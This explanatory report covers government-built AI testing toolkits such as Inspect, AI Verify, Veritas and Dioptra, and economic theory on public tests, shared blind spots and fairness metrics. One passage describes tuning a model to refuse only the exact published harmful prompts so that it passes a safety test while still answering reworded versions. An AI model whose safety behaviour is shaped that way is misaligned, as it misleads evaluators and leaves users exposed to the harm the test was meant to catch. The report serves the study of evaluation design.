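# Effects of Government-Built AI Testing Toolkits on How AI Is Evaluated

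## What government AI testing toolkits are

A government AI testing toolkit is software that a public body releases, or that others write for it, so that anyone can test an AI system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, releases one called Inspect for free. Singapore has released several since 2022, including AI Verify, Project Moonshot and Veritas, which came from its financial regulator. The United States, Japan and India have their own. A firm downloads the code, runs it on its chatbot or credit-scoring model, and decides what to do with the results, which it does not have to share.

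Free government toolkits might improve testing at firms that would otherwise do very little. They might also lead firms to all run the same checks, prepare for those checks and stop looking for other problems. No study has measured either effect directly.

### The four layers

A toolkit can have up to four layers. The harness is the program that runs tests by feeding inputs to a model, recording the outputs and computing scores. A test library contains ready-made tests that run on the harness. A metric is the formula that turns the recorded outputs into a score, such as the share of correct answers. The last layer is a threshold that defines a passing score, or a report template that presents the scores to managers, customers or auditors.

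Most toolkits stop short of a threshold. An Indian tool called Nishpaksh, which checks whether a model treats groups of people equally, goes all the way. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, describe a web dashboard that takes the user through a questionnaire on the risk of bias, then a choice of metrics and thresholds to suit the sector, then the calculation itself. One of the metrics is the statistical parity difference:

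SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Here Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, A = 1 means the privileged group and A = 0 means the unprivileged group. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in the privileged group and 45% in the unprivileged group, the difference is 0.15. Equal approval rates would give zero. If the user had set the threshold at 0.10, the model would fail. The dashboard then produces a report that follows the certification template of the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the Indian body whose fairness standard the tool implements.

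That standard is separate from the tool. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates them in a scheme that runs from laws through written standards and assessment procedures to tools and metrics, and ends with certification. A written standard is a document of requirements that someone has to turn into code before it can test anything. A certificate is a third party's statement that a system or a tester meets the requirements. The AI Verify Foundation, which looks after Singapore's general-purpose toolkits, accredits commercial testing firms through a programme distinct from its free software. A firm that tests itself with the software gets only a report. When the first version came out, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information warned in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that the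 software set no ethical standards and could not guarantee that a tested system was safe or unbiased.

Governments also run tests themselves, without giving the firm the software. In *AITE*, which began in July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests volunteers' models on hidden data. South Korea's science ministry likewise used its own proprietary tools to evaluate a model from the internet company Kakao, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The tests in a toolkit can't be kept secret in this way, because anyone who can run them can also read them.

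### How a test runs

A test in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit, consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The introductory guide gives the example of a small test based on the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to check whether a person can recognise another person's false belief.

The dataset is a table with an input and a target in each row. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The input ends with a question about where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry". This row is easy because Hannah moved the sweater herself. If the question had been about Noah, the right answer would have been the bucket, and a model that answered "pantry" would have confused the sweater's actual location with where Noah believed it was.

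The solver is the series of steps that the harness puts the model through. The example chains three steps. The first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, and the third has the model criticise its reply and answer again.

The model's reply is probably a paragraph, so comparing its text with the target's is a poor way to grade it. For example, one question in another of the UK AI Security Institute's sample tests, on computer security, is how to store passwords. The target answer is salted hashing algorithms such as bcrypt, but a good reply could be worded in many ways. In both tests, the scorer therefore sends the question, target and reply to a language model, which judges whether the reply contains the right fact. The harness marks each row correct or incorrect and averages the marks, so 85 correct rows out of 100 give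 an accuracy of 0.85. It also logs every row so that readers can check the grading.

A single command runs all this, and changing one name in it runs the same test on another company's model. The user has to decide whether 0.85 is good enough for a given purpose, and can also change any part of the test. Removing the self-criticism step, for instance, might lower the score even though the questions stayed the same. Readers therefore learn much less from the statement "We tested it with Inspect" than they might expect.

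### The main toolkits

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released **Inspect** on 10 May 2024. The UK government, in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), called it the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to go into wider use, though Singapore had claimed a very similar first two years earlier. The code is free under the permissive MIT licence and is updated often. The institute's package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), dates that version to 26 September 2026.

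**Inspect Evals** is the test library that goes with it. The institute built it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and general knowledge among the library's subjects. It has since grown from dozens of tests to more than 200, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A London nonprofit now maintains it instead of the government. According to the project page for Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only people the maintainers have already approved may contribute code, but anyone may list their own test in a public register.

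**AI Verify** was built by two Singaporean agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission. They launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and published the source code in June 2023. It includes technical tests and "process checks", in which a firm reports how it manages its system and which documents can prove it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now has 106 process checks under 11 principles, including 17 on safety and one on explainability. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

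**Project Moonshot** is AI Verify's counterpart for applications built on large language models. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted outline on AI Verify Project Moonshot* dates it to 31 May 2024. It combines standard question sets with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. The AI Verify Foundation has since taken it out of beta and joined it to a "Starter Kit" of safety tests for these applications.

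**Veritas** helps banks and insurers apply the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidance on four principles: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The regulator developed it with a consortium of 31 industry members. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023), the first version, in February 2022, covered only fairness, and the second, in June 2023, covered all four principles. Version 2.0 is now more than three years old, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the code.

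**Dioptra** is NIST's harness. It began as a research testbed for attacks on machine learning. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that lets researchers swap datasets, attacks and defences. Its first targets were image classifiers, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, which covered the release of version 1.0.0 in 2024. The software is still being developed, and NIST's project page, *Dioptra*, lists 1.1.0 as the current version and links it to the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

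Japan's **AI Safety Evaluation Environment** dates from September 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as a reference implementation, a working example with datasets that firms can copy and adapt. A task force of companies including NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft then tested it. According to the institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), clear thresholds do not yet exist, and practitioners often lack the confidence to make decisions without them. The task force is still weighing a minimum standard for all against requirements that rise with the risk of each use, and it plans further development.

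India's Nishpaksh is newer still. One of its authors works at the Department of Telecommunications, and the government's AI resource site, AIKosh, offers it for download alongside other responsible-AI tools. More tools may follow. In October 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) named Anvil, a tool for attacking and evaluating language models, among the projects that the national IndiaAI programme had selected.

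These toolkits are all optional, but their results may come to carry legal weight. Interoperable Europe suggested in *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) that such open tools could help firms comply with the EU's AI Act. Japan's task force wants evaluation results to count as evidence that a company took reasonable care. If a court or a large customer accepted a toolkit's report as such evidence, firms would have a reason, largely unrelated to finding faults, to run the official test.

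### Why governments give them away

Governments built these toolkits for several reasons. Allaire complained that benchmark code used to sit inside separate organisations, so teams duplicated each other's work and nobody reviewed it. In Japan, the obstacle was a lack of expertise. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, firms that wanted to follow the official guides first had to turn them into test items and datasets by trial and error. NIST wanted to help buyers as well as developers. Its announcement, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*, mentions government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses that want to check AI developers' claims about their products.

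The other reason is to make results comparable. The UK government hoped that Inspect would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information wanted firms to have a common basis for declaring results, and hoped the experience would contribute to international standards. These governments wanted some uniformity, so it would be odd to count all of it as an unwanted side effect.

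The Trusted AI Commons is a shared repository of evaluation tools that came out of India's AI summit in February 2026. Countries can adapt the tools they take from it to their own rules. CPPR's *India AI Summit* reports that 22 countries endorse the Commons and stresses that it does not require convergence.

### What the toolkits might change

Baseline quality is the quality of testing at the firms that test worst. A free harness with ready-made tests could plausibly raise it, because even a firm with no testing staff can run the tests with a command.

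Homogenization means that different evaluators come to use the same harness, tests, metrics or thresholds. It risks creating a shared blind spot, a fault that everyone using the same test misses for the same reason.

Teaching to the test means improving a product's result on a known test without improving what the test is meant to measure. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact harmful requests in a published test, but the model might still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Scores can also rise unintentionally through contamination, which happens when published test questions end up in a model's training data.

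Narrowing is firms ceasing to look for, or never looking for, risks that the official test omits.

These effects can occur together. Suppose an official test covers five risks. Firm A used to check for one of them, and Firm B checked for all five plus three others. If both switch to the official test, Firm A checks for five risks instead of one, but neither firm checks for the three that only Firm B covered. Any mistake in the official test also misleads both firms. If Firm B then tunes its model to the published questions, its score rises but its product is no safer. Whether the public is better off depends on which firm has the more dangerous product and how serious the three dropped risks are.

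The loss in this example comes entirely from Firm B dropping its own tests. If it had run the official test as well, baseline quality would have risen and nothing would have narrowed. The effect of a toolkit therefore depends heavily on whether firms add it to their own tests or use it to replace them, which cannot be determined from download records.

It also matters which layer firms share. Sharing a harness has the mildest effect, because the same harness can run very different tests. Inspect Evals' *SecQA* asks the model multiple-choice questions with four options, on topics such as the purpose of a guest wireless network, and scores it on accuracy. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* runs on the same harness but uses 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, on subjects such as chemical weapons and terrorism, and a grader checks each reply against four to seven yes-or-no questions. If one firm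 used Inspect to run *SecQA* and another used it to run *FORTRESS*, they would look for almost entirely different things and share only the harness's bugs.

Evaluators who share a test library ask the same questions and leave out the same subjects. A shared metric can mislead all of them even when their data differ. For example, the summary score in Nishpaksh measures how far a model's results are from those of a reference model that the user assumes is fair, rather than how far they are from equality. In the trial that Prakash and colleagues report, the model trained without fairness constraints on race had a statistical parity difference of 0.106, which is closer to zero than the reference model's 0.187, but the formula counts the gap between them as bias.

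A common threshold probably influences firms the most, because it gives them a number to aim for and a reason to stop once they reach it. Inspect has no such threshold, which is one reason that concerns about pass-or-fail exams may not apply to it.

### The missing comparison

Measuring a toolkit's effect would require comparing the testing firms do with it to the testing they would have done without it, which nobody observes. Evaluations of any policy face this problem, but it is unusually bad here because most testing happens in private and firms have no duty to describe it.

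Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure a toolkit's effect. The ten organisations that had tried AI Verify or commented on it by its launch included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. These firms are unlikely to be among the weakest testers, and they would presumably have tested their systems anyway. The firms whose practice defines baseline quality are the least likely to volunteer for a pilot or join a task force, so the effect governments most hope for occurs mainly in firms that nobody is studying.

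Comparing the same firm before and after has a different weakness, which is that testing would have changed since 2022 even if no government had published a toolkit. Language models have gone from a curiosity to a common product in that time, and new laws and questions from customers have come with them.

The UK AI Security Institute, which makes Inspect, says every team attempting serious evaluation has had to develop much of the supporting infrastructure from scratch. It also reports that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken months to build. This is about the closest the public record comes to a before-and-after case, and it is decent evidence that Inspect saves work. It does not show whether Apollo's tests became better or more like other people's.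 Because Apollo was already an expert evaluator with its own framework, the case also has no bearing on a firm that was not testing at all.

No government appears to have run a randomized experiment on how its toolkit affects AI testing. A government could answer part of the question by giving help with the toolkit to a random half of the firms that applied for it, then having independent experts examine the testing in both halves. The available evidence is all indirect and comes from economic models of public tests, the contents of the toolkits, records of use, experiments with testing software, interviews with firms, and the much longer history of official tests for compilers, encryption products and banks.

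## What economic theory predicts when the official test is public

Economists were studying public tests well before governments wrote any for AI. Their models cover speed traps, school exams, building contracts and bank stress tests. None describes a free toolkit that a firm can ignore, but they do show when publishing a test helps and when it does harm.

### Announced and secret checks

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when examiners should announce exactly what an exam will cover. He compared the problem to policing a road when police can watch only a few stretches of it. Drivers who know which stretches are watched slow down there and speed everywhere else. Drivers who don't know weigh the time saved by speeding against the risk of a fine, and slow down either everywhere or nowhere.

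The same reasoning applies to a firm whose product has n hazards. A regulator can examine k of them, and the firm pays a penalty F for each examined hazard that it has not checked and fixed. Checking a hazard costs the firm c. If the regulator picks the k hazards at random and keeps them secret, leaving a hazard unchecked costs the firm (k/n)F on average. The firm therefore checks all n hazards if c is less than (k/n)F, and none if c is more. If the regulator announces which hazards it will examine, the firm checks those k if c is less than F, and ignores the rest.

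In a simple example, an official test examines two of ten hazards, chosen at random, and a firm pays a penalty of 100 for each examined hazard it has not checked. If the choice is kept secret, each unchecked hazard carries an expected penalty of 20. A firm that can check a hazard for 10 will check all ten, while a firm that must spend 30 will check none and accept the penalties. If the two hazards are announced in advance, both firms will check those two, because the penalty of 100 exceeds either firm's cost of checking, and neither will check the other eight.

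The regulator could also announce one of its two examinations and draw the other secretly from the remaining nine hazards. Leaving one of those nine unchecked then costs a firm 100/9, or about 11, on average, which is just enough to make the low-cost firm check everything.

| Cost of checking one hazard | Both examinations secret | Both announced | One announced, one secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hazards checked | 2 | 10 |
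| 30 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools and concluded that students who find learning difficult do better when they know the exact requirements, while abler students benefit from a vaguer standard. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) made a similar case for concentrating incentives. Police who want to minimise crime may do best with intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance rather than constant light surveillance.

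The example assumes that all hazards are equally harmful and that a firm can avoid the penalty only by fixing the hazard. It therefore covers narrowing but not teaching to the test, which could let a developer pass both announced examinations without removing any hazard. Some vendors have built products to pass official tests in a similar way.

A bigger difference from this example is that most toolkits come with no examination and no penalty. A free toolkit instead lowers the cost of checking. Suppose there is no regulator, but each unchecked hazard costs a firm 15 on average in complaints and repairs. The firm that must spend 30 to check each hazard checks nothing. If a toolkit cuts the cost of checking two hazards to 5, the firm will check those two. The firm that spends only 10 per hazard was already checking all ten and has no reason to stop. The toolkit therefore raises baseline quality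 without narrowing what either firm checks.

For testing to narrow, other people must also treat a good official result as enough. Suppose customers accept the official report and stop asking about anything else, or a court treats it as proof of reasonable care, as Japan's task force hopes. The firm might then lose only 8, rather than 15, from each hazard that the toolkit leaves out. Each check costs 10, so it would drop all eight. On this reasoning, the danger comes more from that reliance on the official result than from the software being public.

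### Effort moves to the measured task

These examples leave out that testers have limited hours, so a firm that checks two hazards has less time for the other eight. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of what a worker does. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of the idea feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a cruder response from 1989, when a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to the state's test to improve her own rating.

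In the model, the worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. The worker dislikes risk and finds effort costly beyond some point, but will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best bonus per unit of measured work is then

α = B₁ − (C₁₂/C₂₂)B₂

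where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the worker's costs change, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the measurement is noisy, the bonus should be smaller still.

Suppose B₁ is 6 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks don't affect each other, the bonus should be 6. If every extra hour on the measured task displaces half an hour of the other, the bonus should be 2. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. The ratio can also be negative, which means doing one task makes the other easier. If an extra hour on the measured task leads to an extra half hour on the other, the bonus should rise to 10.

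The case for rewarding official tests therefore depends heavily on whether they displace a firm's other testing, and it isn't clear whether they do. A firm with one safety tester has to take the hours for official tests from that person's other work. But a firm that has connected its product to a test harness and taught someone to read the logs has already done much of the work needed to run its own tests. Nobody appears to have measured how much official AI tests displace or encourage firms' other testing.

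Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case in which a homeowner can tell whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and the contractor can move attention freely between them and speed, any bonus for speed makes the contractor neglect them completely. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that the contractor does decent work without a bonus. It isn't a strong argument against rewarding good scores on a public test when a firm would otherwise do no testing, because that firm has no unmeasured effort to lose.

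Their remedy for the general problem is to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hardest to measure to another. In an AI firm, one team could run the official test while another, with its own budget, looked for whatever the test omits. This is realistic for a large developer but much less so for a company with a single chatbot and no safety staff.

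### Secrecy and the pass mark

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020), the firm is a bank that, unlike Lazear's drivers, has better information than the examiner. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it wants to take more risk than is good for society. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate from its own model. The bank passes if it holds the safe asset or if the regulator's estimate for the risky one is above a pass mark.

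Suppose the bank gains u from holding the risky asset if it passes and loses c if it fails. If it expects to pass with probability p, it takes the risk when

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank knows whether an asset will pass, so p is either 0 or 1. The bank then ignores its own knowledge and buys every asset that will pass, even those it knows the regulator has overrated. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to use what it knows, because bad assets are more likely to fail.

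Secrecy has a drawback too, because it can make a bank reject good assets. A bank with u = 10 and c = 40 buys the risky asset only if it is at least 80% sure of passing, so it will turn down a good asset that has a 70% chance. Leitner and Williams proved that secrecy is still always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. The regulator can make the test easier until fear of failing no longer keeps the bank away from so many good assets.

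That argument fails when one pass mark has to suit very different banks. A reckless bank that loses only 2 from failing will take the risk even if its chance of passing is only 17%. If the regulator makes the test easy enough to reassure the cautious bank, the reckless one can hold almost anything. In such cases, revealing the estimate can be better. AI firms differ at least as much as large banks do, so for AI this exception may matter more than the main result.

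A regulator can also reveal part of what it knows, for example by telling the bank only when the regulator's estimate is very high. A bank that hears nothing infers that its asset is more likely to fail and becomes more careful. Some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk, according to the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023).

Leitner and Williams's discussion of banks' own research is particularly relevant to narrowing. In a simple extension of their model, a bank that must pay to find out how its asset would perform does so only if the regulator's estimate is secret, because otherwise the answer would not change what the bank does. Similarly, a firm that knows it will pass a test could stop looking for faults. Leitner and Williams admit that their result depends on the details. Under secrecy, a bank might instead spend its money on predicting the test,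 which would teach it little about risk. Publication would then at least avoid that waste.

They also warn that banks could crowd into the sample portfolios that a regulator publishes to illustrate its model, because banks can predict the results for those portfolios. The issue has also arisen in practice. According to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*, lawmakers have challenged a Federal Reserve proposal to make its stress tests more transparent.

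These results depend on a pass mark with a real penalty for missing it, so they apply to today's toolkits only to the extent that customers, courts or regulators start treating a certain score as a pass.

### Staying with an old test

A public test can also outlive its usefulness. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this problem for standards in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, firms using an old standard decide in turn whether to switch to a new one, and each gains from using the same standard as the others. If every firm knows that all the others prefer the new standard, they all switch, because the first can count on the rest to follow. If firms are unsure about each other's preferences, they can stay with the old standard even when all of them would be better off switching together.

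For example, suppose two firms each get a benefit of 5 from reporting results on the old test. If both switched to a better test, each would get 8. A firm that switches alone gets only 2, because customers can't compare its results with anything. Switching is worthwhile only if the firm thinks the other is at least 50% likely to switch too. If each firm puts the chance at 40%, both will keep using the old test.

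Farrell and Saloner's next paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), added existing users and a gradual transition. Firms that switch early bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility, which discourages them from going first. Firms can also switch too readily, because they ignore the users they leave stranded on the old standard. The economist Stephen Margolis is sceptical of this whole literature and thinks economists have been too quick to treat new technologies as a special case.

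Unlike these standards, a government toolkit has someone in charge of it. Its maintainers can release a new version and move most users to it together, so no one has to switch first. But this works only while someone maintains the toolkit. If banks still reported results from Veritas 2.0, any bank that adopted something newer would have to switch without the others.

Firms can also replace a test more easily than the harness that runs it. A firm that uses Inspect can replace an outdated set of questions, but it would have to rewrite its own tests to stop using Inspect. However, being stuck with a harness is less harmful than being stuck with a test.

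### Shared blind spots

When many evaluators use the same test, their mistakes are no longer independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models this problem in hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

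Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a better algorithm can make two firms hire worse people on average. Their proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm, even though both would do better if they both used their own recruiters.

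This happens because the firm hiring second from a shared list often has to take the list's second choice, when a separate ranking would have given it its own first choice. Each firm also ignores that its own more accurate pick leaves its rival a worse pool of candidates.

The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, it was about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. There is no loss when the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, or under one standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

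Only part of this applies to AI testing, because AI evaluators don't compete for a limited supply of faults. A second opinion is still valuable, and it can be much more valuable in testing than in hiring.

Suppose five evaluators test the same model for a particular fault, and each misses it with probability 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose they all switch to a shared tool that misses the fault with probability 0.1. Each evaluator is now a third as likely to miss the fault. But when the tool misses it, all five do, so the fault goes undetected 10% of the time, about 41 times as often as before.

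Whether the shared tool is better depends on who benefits when one evaluator finds the fault. If all five are examining the same widely used model and would warn each other, the chance that they all miss the fault is what matters, and the shared tool is the worse choice. If they are five firms that each test their own product and keep the results private, one firm's discovery doesn't help another's customers. Those customers are better off with the shared tool's 10% miss rate than with a 30% one, although a miss will affect all five firms at once. Firms mostly use toolkits in private, so the example is a weaker argument against shared tools than it first appears.

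The evaluators could also keep their old methods and add the shared tool. If the tool's mistakes are independent of theirs, each evaluator then misses the fault 3% of the time, and all five miss it about 0.02% of the time. Both rates are lower than with the old methods alone or the shared tool alone.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The 0.24% figure depends on the evaluators making mistakes independently. Software engineers have relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million.

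Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this on 27 versions of a program, which programmers at two universities wrote independently from the same specification. They compared how often several versions failed on the same input with how often this would happen if the versions failed independently. A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), restates the finding that the individual versions were extremely reliable but failed together on substantially more inputs than independence would predict.

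The programmers had not copied each other. Their mistakes were probably linked because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and people with similar training get the same ones wrong.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, saying that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the related conclusion that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. They also argued that the informal arguments for the assumption are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

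Suppose 5% of faults are so obscure that all five evaluators miss them, and each evaluator independently misses about 26% of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at 30%. All five would then miss about 5.1% of faults. That is 21 times the rate if all their misses were independent, but still only half the rate for the shared tool. If about 10% of faults were that obscure, separate testing would lose its advantage, and the shared tool would be better both on average and in the worst case.

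Knight and Leveson's result therefore weakens the case against a common test but doesn't refute it. Evaluators who work independently get less diversity than they might expect, but still more than if they all used the same software. The programs in the experiment also did a well-specified task with right answers, whereas AI evaluators have to decide what to look for. Their choices might differ more than the programmers' mistakes did, or less if they have all read the same papers.

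The question is topical again because language models can now easily write many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Evaluators could generate their own tests just as easily, but if five firms ask the same language model to write them, the tests may well have the same omissions.

### When theory favours publishing

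Publication looks best when many firms have little capacity to test. In the example of ten hazards, only firms that can test at low cost check anything if the test is secret. If the hazards and products are all equally dangerous, publication prevents more harm than secrecy only when fewer than 20% of firms can test at low cost. But if the aim is to raise baseline quality, publication is better regardless of that share, because the worst firms go from zero checks to two.

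The developers of the most powerful AI models can afford extensive testing, and their products can probably do the most damage. If so, a regulator that cared about total harm would want secret tests for those developers and public ones for the many small firms that build on their models. A government could do both, since publishing a toolkit does not prevent it from also running a secret test.

The 20% figure rises with the share of the danger that the public test covers. Suppose the two announced hazards cause 70% of all the harm. Announcement then prevents 70% of the harm at every firm, and secrecy does better only if more than 70% of firms would respond by checking everything. Displacement also does less harm when coverage is good, because the work that firms drop matters less. But a regulator has to know which hazards matter most before it can choose them, and this is hard to know for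 a new technology.

Revising the test often discourages firms from tuning their models to its questions. Suppose a real fix for a hazard costs 30 and lasts a year, while tuning a model to the current questions costs 5 and works until the questions change. With one set of questions a year, tuning is far cheaper. At six sets a year the two cost the same, and with a new set every month, tuning costs 60 a year, so the firm should fix the hazard instead. This works only if the new questions test the same hazard differently enough that the old tuning fails.

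If a regulator revised the list of hazards by announcing two new ones each year, even a high-cost firm would address all ten within five years. Under a secret test, a firm with the same costs would never address all ten. Revision works only if the earlier fixes last, however. AI developers often replace the model underneath a product within months, and the firm may then have to check the old hazards again even though the current test no longer covers them. A toolkit could avoid this by keeping the old tests and adding new ones, but it would become slower and more expensive to run. Revision also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, and comparable results were one of the main things governments wanted from toolkits.

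## What the toolkits measure and leave out

A public test does less harm when it covers most of the danger, so a toolkit's effects depend partly on what it measures. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the broadest review of official tools, covers more than 30 tools and related documents from 13 countries and several international organisations. Kaye and Dixon finished it for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, in October 2023, before Britain released Inspect or Singapore released Project Moonshot.

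### The 38% figure

Kaye and Dixon examined in detail the 18 tools that fully met their definition, which covered anything "for mapping, measuring, or managing AI systems and their risks" that puts principles of trustworthy AI into practice. Because this definition extended well beyond software, the 18 included Chile's standard terms for government purchases of AI, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a spreadsheet from the UK's data protection regulator. Only AI Verify and Veritas supplied code of their own. The rest were guides, questionnaires and catalogues of other people's tools.

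The list of tools with unsuitable methods included seven of the 18, or just under 39%. To be listed, a tool had to mention, recommend or include SHAP, LIME, or a fairness measure derived from the US four-fifths rule. SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a model's decisions. The seven were AI Verify, Veritas, the Chilean purchasing terms, an Indian policy paper, a handbook from the Inter-American Development Bank, a framework from the US Government Accountability Office, and the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools.

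Kaye and Dixon counted a tool toward the 38% if it merely mentioned a disputed method. They included one Veritas document that suggested SHAP or LIME, even though it warned that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". They included the US framework because it named AI Fairness 360, a free library from IBM, as an example of useful guidance, although the objection was to only one algorithm among the library's many methods. The 38% is therefore the share of tools that refer to a disputed method, not the share that give wrong answers. It could also understate the share of faulty tools, because the count covered only three methods.

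Later accounts dropped these qualifications. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes". Andrews wrote in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that more than a third had critical flaws. Kaye was more careful about Veritas, telling Andrews that the researchers did not know enough about the tool to say how much the reference to the four-fifths rule affected how it worked.

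The list is better evidence of homogenization than of error. Four of the seven tools, including both toolkits with code, named or contained AI Fairness 360. Governments on different continents had turned to the same free library, so a mistake in it could have reached all their users even if the governments had never shared code with each other. Both toolkits also drew on Fairlearn, a similar library that Microsoft started.

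The effect of the criticism is hard to judge. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the concerns but told Andrews that the organisation could not vet every tool in its catalogue and did not endorse them. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems. By January 2024, Kaye was saying only that AI Verify had included IBM's algorithm "at some point". It is unclear whether AI Verify still relies on SHAP, and Veritas has had no known release since the review. The World Privacy Forum promised to keep its report up to date, but no updated count seems to have appeared.

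### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines published in 1978. An employer compares the share of applicants it selects from each group. If one group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not. In 2023 the chair of the agency that enforces equal employment law called the rule "a check" and warned employers not to rely on it alone.

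Programmers then turned the rule, a rough screen for American employers, into code available as a fairness test for any model in any country. A 2015 research paper used the 80% figure to define disparate impact, IBM's library drew on that paper, and AI Verify's pilot version included IBM's library.

The rule has a serious weakness in lending because it does not account for which applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups.

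| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 50 | 45 |
| Good payers | 50 | 60 |
| Good payers approved | 45 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| Bad payers approved | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

The approval rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9, so the model passes comfortably. But a good payer has a 40% chance of rejection in group B, against 10% in group A. The model is worse at telling good payers from bad ones in group B, where the good payers it rejects are partly offset in the approval rate by the bad payers it approves. The equal opportunity metric, which compares approval rates among good payers only, would show a gap of 30 percentage points.

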